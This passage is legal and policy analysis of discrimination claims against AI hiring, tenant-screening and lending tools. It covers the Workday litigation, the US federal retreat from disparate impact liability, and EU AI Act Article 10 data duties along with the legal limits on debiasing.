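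The age claims follow a different rule from Title VII claims. An employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that this defense does not require the employer to consider less discriminatory alternatives. Showing that the employer could have used a debiased model would therefore help these plaintiffs less than it would help plaintiffs alleging race or sex discrimination.

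The plaintiffs have struggled to get the figures they need. In May 2026 a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, ruled that Workday could withhold the data from its own bias tests because its lawyers had selected it to give legal advice. She also found that Workday did not control its customers' records of applicants. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) adds that some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the records from Workday. Beeler did order Workday to hand over its reports to the government on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools itself. Those reports count employees, but calculating a selection rate also requires the number of applicants.

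Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". The plaintiffs cannot check the statement about testing. Even if the technology does look only at qualifications, that would not defeat a disparate impact claim, because qualifications can differ between groups and can act as proxies for protected traits. For example, Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution.

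#### The rulings of 2026

In March 2026 Lin held that the age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees. On 22 June she refused to dismiss the claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday had argued that the Act did not apply because many applicants lived in other states. Lin found it enough that the complaint alleged Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. She also held that a vendor can be directly liable under the Act for what it does on an employer's behalf, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She let one plaintiff continue her disability claim, which included new allegations about medical leave as a proxy for illness. Lin dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim and the theory that Workday was liable as an employer in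 its own right, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

Workday then asked to immediately appeal the ruling on age. Lin refused in July, according to Law360's case log, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify nationwide classes. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past discrimination. Workday denies this. If the plaintiffs are right, the software copies the decisions of earlier selectors, as the program at St George's did.

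Workday's reply of 10 November attacks the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 people in the collective, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the plaintiffs' data did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not switched on a disputed feature as from the 112 that had.

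That last comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because most employers reject most applications, so rejections would be expected in both groups of employers. It would be more useful to compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants with the feature on and with it off, but neither side has published that comparison. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. So far, no court has found that Workday's tools disadvantaged anyone or that its training data was biased.

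### Tenants and borrowers

The Supreme Court confirmed in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that disparate impact also applies to housing, but judges have disagreed about whether a company that only screens tenants is liable.

In *Louis v. SafeRent*, a Black woman in Massachusetts was denied an apartment because of her tenant screening score, although a housing voucher would have covered much of her rent. She and others alleged that the score relied heavily on credit history, left out the value of vouchers and disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. A judge let the main housing claims proceed in 2023. SafeRent settled in 2024 for more than $2.2 million without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to stop scoring applicants with vouchers unless outside experts had validated the score. Removing prejudice from the credit records would not have made the score account for vouchers.

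The screening company CoreLogic won a similar dispute in Connecticut. Its software had flagged the criminal record of a disabled man whose mother wanted him to move in with her. After a trial, a federal judge ruled in 2023 that CoreLogic was not liable under the Fair Housing Act, because the landlord chose the settings and decided whom to accept. Workday makes much the same argument about employers. Lin accepted the agency theory, but that means only that Workday must answer the claim, and it could still win at trial as CoreLogic did.

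The clearest lending example involving data is a July 2025 settlement in which the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. She also alleged that Earnest had trained a model on arbitrary, discretionary decisions by its staff and had not tested its models for disparate impact. No court ruled on these allegations. Better training labels might have fixed the problem with staff decisions, but the college default rate would have remained a problem even if every figure was accurate.

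### How far the federal government has withdrawn

When Mobley's suit faced dismissal in 2024, the EEOC filed a brief supporting him. It cited its own guidance on measuring the adverse impact of hiring algorithms, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

The change began on 23 April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In July the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. By the end of September the EEOC was closing complaints that rested on disparate impact alone, according to an internal memo obtained by the Associated Press. Workers could still sue, but the EEOC would no longer use its power to demand an employer's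 records to investigate these complaints. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money.

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. The Office did not conclude that the doctrine itself must disappear. It would keep disparate impact as a way to expose practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination, subject to three limits:

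- An employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements would count as job-related unless shown otherwise.
- A worker would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, and plead facts to support this from the start.
- A worker would also have to prove that an available alternative was equally effective and had less impact.

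The Uniform Guidelines treat a selection method with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. The Office called that requirement "onerous", as Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) notes.

The EEOC has since moved to withdraw reports and guidance used to measure disparities. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex, the same kind that Beeler had ordered Workday to produce. According to the National Law Review, the agency's regulatory agenda also projected a final rule in November, effective in January 2027, to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines. That rule would remove the EEOC's version of the four-fifths guideline but would not change the statute or the case law on significance. The guideline never bound the courts, because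 Title VII lets the EEOC make binding rules only about procedure, record-keeping and reporting, as the agency acknowledges in its regulatory plan.

### The dispute over the June opinion

The Office's main argument starts from the Constitution, which forbids the government to discriminate by race but does not require equal results. If an employer risks a lawsuit whenever its results differ by race, its safest response is to adjust decisions until the results match. The government would then be pressing private companies to discriminate by race, which it may not do itself. The Office points to *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. It also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited a similar rule on discriminatory results in voting law to cases where the circumstances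 strongly suggest intent.

This concern has some basis in the Court's decisions. The majority in *Inclusive Communities* warned that liability based solely on statistics could lead to racial quotas. Nearly every selection method also affects some groups more than others, so a rule against every disparity would be unworkable.

Title VII does not prohibit every disparity, though, because employers can justify their practices. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute without mentioning intent, and said it wanted to restore the idea of business necessity from *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. Even in *Wards Cove*, the test was whether a practice served the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way". The Office's standard, which requires only that a practice be rational, convenient or helpful, looks easier to meet than the *Wards Cove* test that Congress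 rejected.

*Griggs* is also hard to reconcile with the Office's position, since the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power after the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office replies that those findings were doubtful, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about Duke Power, but the Court based its decision on the consequences of the company's practices.

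The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability* makes the practical objection that employers already turn away qualified people for reasons unrelated to the work, and gives AI reviews of CVs as one example. The opinion would matter a great deal for such tools because a model can learn a penalty from old records without anyone intending it or knowing about it. If liability requires a strong inference of intent, and any plausible link with the job is a defence, most of these penalties would be lawful. A plaintiff might still succeed against a penalty as arbitrary as marking down members of a women's chess team.

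### What private plaintiffs and states can still do

According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the opinion binds only the EEOC. It does not amend Title VII, and workers can still bring disparate impact claims in court under federal and state law. In *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects defendants to adopt the Office's arguments, so judges will have to decide how much of the opinion to accept.

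Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing hiring tools for unintended bias. Stopping would be risky, because an employer that has never measured a disparity can still lose a private lawsuit over it and will have prepared no justification.

States have become more important as federal agencies have withdrawn. Massachusetts reached its settlement with Earnest less than three months after the executive order. Lin's June ruling may matter more, because it allows applicants anywhere in the country to use California law against a vendor that runs its tools from California, where many software companies are based. Federal agencies cannot repeal these state laws. But the Office bases much of its argument on the Fourteenth Amendment, which also binds the states.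 If the Supreme Court accepted that argument in a Title VII case, defendants would soon use it against state laws too.

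## Legal duties to clean training data, and legal limits on doing so

An organisation can lose a discrimination case in Europe or the United States without anyone proving that its training data was biased. But the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require companies to look for bias in their data before they sell certain AI systems, whether or not those systems have harmed anyone.

### What Article 10 requires

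Article 10 covers high-risk systems, which include those for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems would be high-risk, according to Meding. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, rather than on the deployer, which uses it.

The provider must examine its data for biases that are likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law", and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. This duty covers the data used to train and tune a model and to test the finished system. The *Article 10* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the current wording beside the original.

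The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as complete and free of errors as possible. They must suit the people and setting the provider intends the system for. A provider that trained a lending model on data about city dwellers and sold it to rural banks could therefore break the rule even if every record was accurate.

A model can still learn to discriminate from representative data. A full set of decisions by the selection panel at St George's would have represented its applicants perfectly, so only an examination for bias could have revealed the problem. But the Act does not define bias, say how to measure it or set a threshold for it. Meding thinks legislators were mainly thinking of the diversity of training data, and adds that predicting the individual outputs of large models is very hard, if not impossible.

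Besides cleaning records, Article 10 requires a provider's data practices to cover design choices, labelling and assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Under this rule, the developer of the American health-care algorithm would have had to state its assumption that a patient's costs show how much care the patient needs. Stating the assumption would not have corrected it, but a reviewer could then have challenged it before hospitals used the algorithm.

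If a high-risk system is built without training, these duties apply only to its testing data. The Dutch student grant agency used hand-written risk rules. Even if those rules had counted as AI, Article 10 would have covered only any data used to test them.

### A delayed start and unfinished standards

No provider has to comply with Article 10 yet. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them in a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

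Some systems may never have to comply. If a provider puts one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.) A hiring tool for private employers that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from Article 10 for years. It is unclear whether retraining the tool on better data would count as a significant change. If so, the rule would discourage the provider from improving the tool.

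Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 10 lacks. Authorities will presume that a provider complies with the Act if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one that the Commission has requested and the EU has listed in its Official Journal. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still lists the one on bias, prEN 18283, as under development. DIN, the German standards institute, dates a draft November 2026 in its catalogue entry, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

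According to the DIN abstract, the draft covers bias from the design of algorithms as well as bias in data, which would make it broader than the examination in Article 10. But the bias it covers includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". An employer that specifies punctual workers might not regard lower scores for applicants with an immigrant background as unwanted. A court would look at the effect on those applicants, regardless of the specification.

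To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the preceding consultation had a positive result. Comments from that consultation would then have to wait for the next version, so a good objection to the bias standard could come too late to change the first version. A technical specification on treating unwanted bias in prediction models already exists, but it is only a recommendation, according to *Standardised bias?*, an article about the standards bodies.

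### Whether compliance defeats a discrimination claim

Complying with Article 10 of the AI Act will probably not defeat a discrimination claim. The Act does not directly regulate the outputs of most high-risk systems, so ordinary discrimination law can still apply to them. Article 10 also refers to discrimination that EU law already prohibits, which would make little sense if compliance replaced that law. Meding notes that the courts have yet to decide how the Act and discrimination law interact, and explains that lawyers could treat the Act as a special law, which takes priority over general law on the matters it covers.

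Following a harmonised standard would create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, but not with equality law. The hypothetical employer that reweighed its hiring records could have used representative data, examined them for bias and documented its correction, and its model would still favour men. A rejected woman could then require the employer to justify the difference.

The documentation could help either side in a discrimination claim. An employer could use records of where its labels came from to show that the model identifies good workers, while a claimant could use test results to show that the provider knew of a disparity and ignored it. The omnibus lets equality bodies request these documents from the national authorities that enforce the Act, and those authorities must get them from the provider or deployer if necessary. It does not give rejected applicants this power, so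 they would need an equality body to make the request.

The digital rights network EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists this kind of oversight among the safeguards that the omnibus "weakens or complicates", though equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly.

### Duties that go beyond the data

Meding mainly criticizes the Act for concentrating its discrimination rules on biased data and tending to overlook other sources of bias, such as design choices in the algorithm. Article 10 does mention "design choices", but in a list of data practices, so a court might read the phrase narrowly. Evidence from deployed systems supports Meding's concern. In British police searches, for example, changing the threshold greatly reduced the gaps in false matches without any change to the training data.

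Other parts of the Act address some of what Article 10 leaves out.

| Subject | Duty | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The provider identifies and reduces foreseeable risks to fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Someone must judge which remaining risks are acceptable |
| Documentation (Article 11) | The provider records the metrics it used for accuracy and potentially discriminatory impacts | No maximum disparity |
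| Human oversight (Article 14) | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it | People often follow biased advice |
| Accuracy and feedback (Article 15) | The system is accurate enough, and the provider limits feedback loops | The feedback rule covers only systems that keep learning after release |
| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | The provider reviews experience from use and corrects problems | The provider may not know who the system was used on |
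| Impact assessment (Article 27) | Some deployers assess the effect on fundamental rights before use | Most private employers are exempt |

In Amsterdam, the reweighted model appeared to treat nationalities almost equally before launch, and the bias against Dutch applicants emerged only in the pilot. Monitoring would be more likely to reveal such a reversal than examining the training data. Providers must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Unlawful discrimination could therefore trigger a report if someone detects it.

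Article 27 requires an impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary company that screens CVs is exempt. Meding describes the duty too narrowly, as applying only to public bodies. The omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of the assessment they make under data protection law. This saves work, but EDRi warns that it could narrow the impact assessment to data protection risks.

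Despite these gaps, there is a good argument for data duties. Meding cites the view that they address the root cause of bias. Discrimination law usually takes effect after someone has suffered harm, suspected the reason and found evidence, whereas a data duty protects people who will never know that a model assessed them. A data duty is also efficient, because one provider may supply hundreds of employers. The experiment by Cowgill and colleagues supports data duties, since giving engineers representative data worked better than telling them how to correct a skewed sample.

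Providers may not know how customers will use a system, so Meding warns that a provider's own fairness tests may be incomplete or unsuited to the context. Legal duties on training data make most sense as a first check, followed by tests on the people the deployer assesses.

### Laws that measure outcomes

New York City regulates hiring tools by their results. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may use certain automated tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two, and divides each rate by the highest in its category. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

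An audit of the hypothetical employer's model would show a ratio of 0.5 for women, however carefully the employer had reweighed its data. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish that figure and keep using the model. Rejected women could then use the figure as evidence in a lawsuit. The audit does not cover age or disability, so it would not help with most of the kinds of claims made against Workday.

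Few employers seem to have published the bias audits required by New York City's Local Law 144. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions. Each employer decides whether its tool qualifies, and one with a bad audit result has a reason to decide that it doesn't.

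The city has not checked these decisions closely. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

California's regulations on automated decisions in employment, in force since October 2025, make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. The quality of the tests and the employer's response to the results are also relevant. The regulations do not require testing, but they give employers a reason to do it, without treating a test as conclusive. Employers must also keep the related records for four years.

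An amendment to Illinois's civil rights law, effective January 2026, forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, or to use postcodes as proxies for protected characteristics. As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to carry out impact assessments. In 2025 legislators postponed its start to the end of June 2026, and the text may have changed since.

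Outcomes are much closer than training data to what a court will consider. But New York's experience shows that a law about outcomes may achieve little if employers decide whether it applies to them and officials rarely check. Nobody can yet say whether Article 10, which covers data, will do better, because its duties have not started.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

To compare how a model treats different groups, a developer needs to know who belongs to each group. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids organisations from processing data on ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data that identify a person. Sex and age are not listed, so developers can more easily test for bias against women or older people than against ethnic minorities.

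The GDPR has exceptions, and the AI Act adds one for bias. It was originally in Article 10 and applied only to providers of high-risk systems. The omnibus moved it to a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers and providers of other AI systems. This exception already applies, so organisations can prepare before the main duties start. It lets them use sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under six conditions:

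- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse and applies strong security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other identifiers.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
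- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data were not enough.

According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities responded to the proposed extension in January 2026 by recommending that such processing be allowed only where strictly necessary, within a clearly defined scope and with strong safeguards. The final text applies the strict necessity test and all six conditions to the newly covered organisations too. It also states that the extension creates no duty to look for bias, so a company whose system is not high-risk may test it for bias but does not have to.

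These conditions protect people from misuse of their data, but some of them make good testing harder. The ban on access by other parties could limit outside auditors to seeing only totals, as data protection law did with the journalists in Amsterdam. The duty to delete the data also means that an organisation may have to collect it again to check whether bias has returned after a correction.

Even when a legal exception allows developers to use sensitive data, they may not have it. A software provider may have no contact with the applicants its customers assess, and applicants may not want to tell an employer their religion or ethnic origin. Developers can estimate ethnicity from names and postcodes, but errors in those estimates affect the results of tests for bias.

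### When debiasing may itself be unlawful

Correcting for bias can be unlawful even when the developer has permission to use sensitive data. Most debiasing methods use a protected characteristic, and someone who loses out may claim that the correction discriminated against them. The legal risk depends largely on whether the developer changes the training data or decisions about individuals.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, New Haven discarded firefighters' exam results because it feared a disparate impact claim from Black and Hispanic candidates, who had passed at much lower rates. Firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment. The city could have defended its decision only with "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. The difference in pass rates was not enough,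 because the exams might have been justified.

The Court was concerned that candidates had prepared for the exams and relied on them. It also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. This suggests that correcting a model before it scores anyone is legally safer than discarding its scores afterwards. A federal appeals court made a similar distinction in *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013). It ruled against a white officer who had done well on an old promotion exam, because the city had replaced the exam as part of a general overhaul.

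American employers have much less freedom to adjust individual scores. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden them to change scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a CV-screening model counts as an employment test, an employer could not equalise selection rates by setting a lower cut-off for women.

Reweighing is easier to defend than feature repair because it uses only the sex of past applicants, and the finished model can score new applicants without knowing their sex. Feature repair has to change each new applicant's features as well as the training data, so the applicant's sex directly changes the score that an employer or university sees. A court may well treat this as adjusting individual results.

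Later cases have not settled whether an organisation may choose a neutral rule because of its effect on racial groups. In 2023 the Supreme Court ended the use of race in university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. That year, in *Coalition for TJ*, a federal appeals court upheld admissions rules that a Virginia school board had adopted for a selective high school, partly to increase diversity. Those applying the rules did not know applicants' race. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. A reweighted model resembles the Virginia rules, but neither case involved training data. The federal government's opposition to disparate-impact liability makes legal challenges more likely.

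#### European rules on positive action

EU law allows positive action to help disadvantaged groups, within limits that the Court of Justice has set mainly in cases about jobs for women. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer also had to consider reasons specific to the male candidate. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a university post to a less qualified woman.

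Adding points to every woman's score would be hard to defend, because it gives an automatic preference and can put a woman ahead of a more qualified man. The Court was more flexible about earlier stages of selection. In *Badeck* (2000) it accepted a rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where they were underrepresented. That could matter for screening tools, which often decide who gets an interview rather than who gets the job.

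British law allows an employer to prefer a candidate from an underrepresented group only if the candidates are equally qualified. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled against Cheshire Police, which had treated 127 candidates as equally qualified because they had all passed the same stage of selection. An employer could face a similar ruling if it used a model that treats everyone above a threshold as equally qualified and then favours one group among them.

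These rules are hard to apply to reweighing, because no new applicant gets a preference for being a woman. A rejected man might still argue that the developer chose the weights because of sex, and these rulings don't settle whether he would be right. The developer would have a stronger case with evidence that assessors had wrongly marked qualified women as unqualified, because correcting for that error would make the model more accurate. Without such evidence, equalising the records looks more like a preference. Developers therefore have another reason to find out why groups differ before they change the data.

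### Whether debiasing is the wrong question

In *Beyond Debiasing*, a 2021 report for EDRi, Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses argue that a focus on debiasing turns social and political problems into technical ones, leaves too much to the companies that build the systems, and draws attention away from whether an organisation should use the system at all. For example, a city might spend years reducing the gap between groups in a fraud model without asking whether it should be scoring welfare applicants for suspicion.

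Amsterdam's leaders gave the usual reply that human decisions are biased too. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes human judgement is fair, but it only compares two ways of doing the same task. The Participation Council's objection to screening every applicant would apply equally to an unbiased model and an unbiased caseworker.

The EDRi report's criticism applies well to Article 10, which requires data to suit a system's intended purpose but does not require anyone to justify that purpose. It applies less to the AI Act as a whole, because the Act bans some uses of AI outright, and the omnibus added a ban on systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. From December 2027, a city that wants to use a new high-risk welfare model will also have to assess its effect on fundamental rights first, which gives officials an opportunity to decide against using it.
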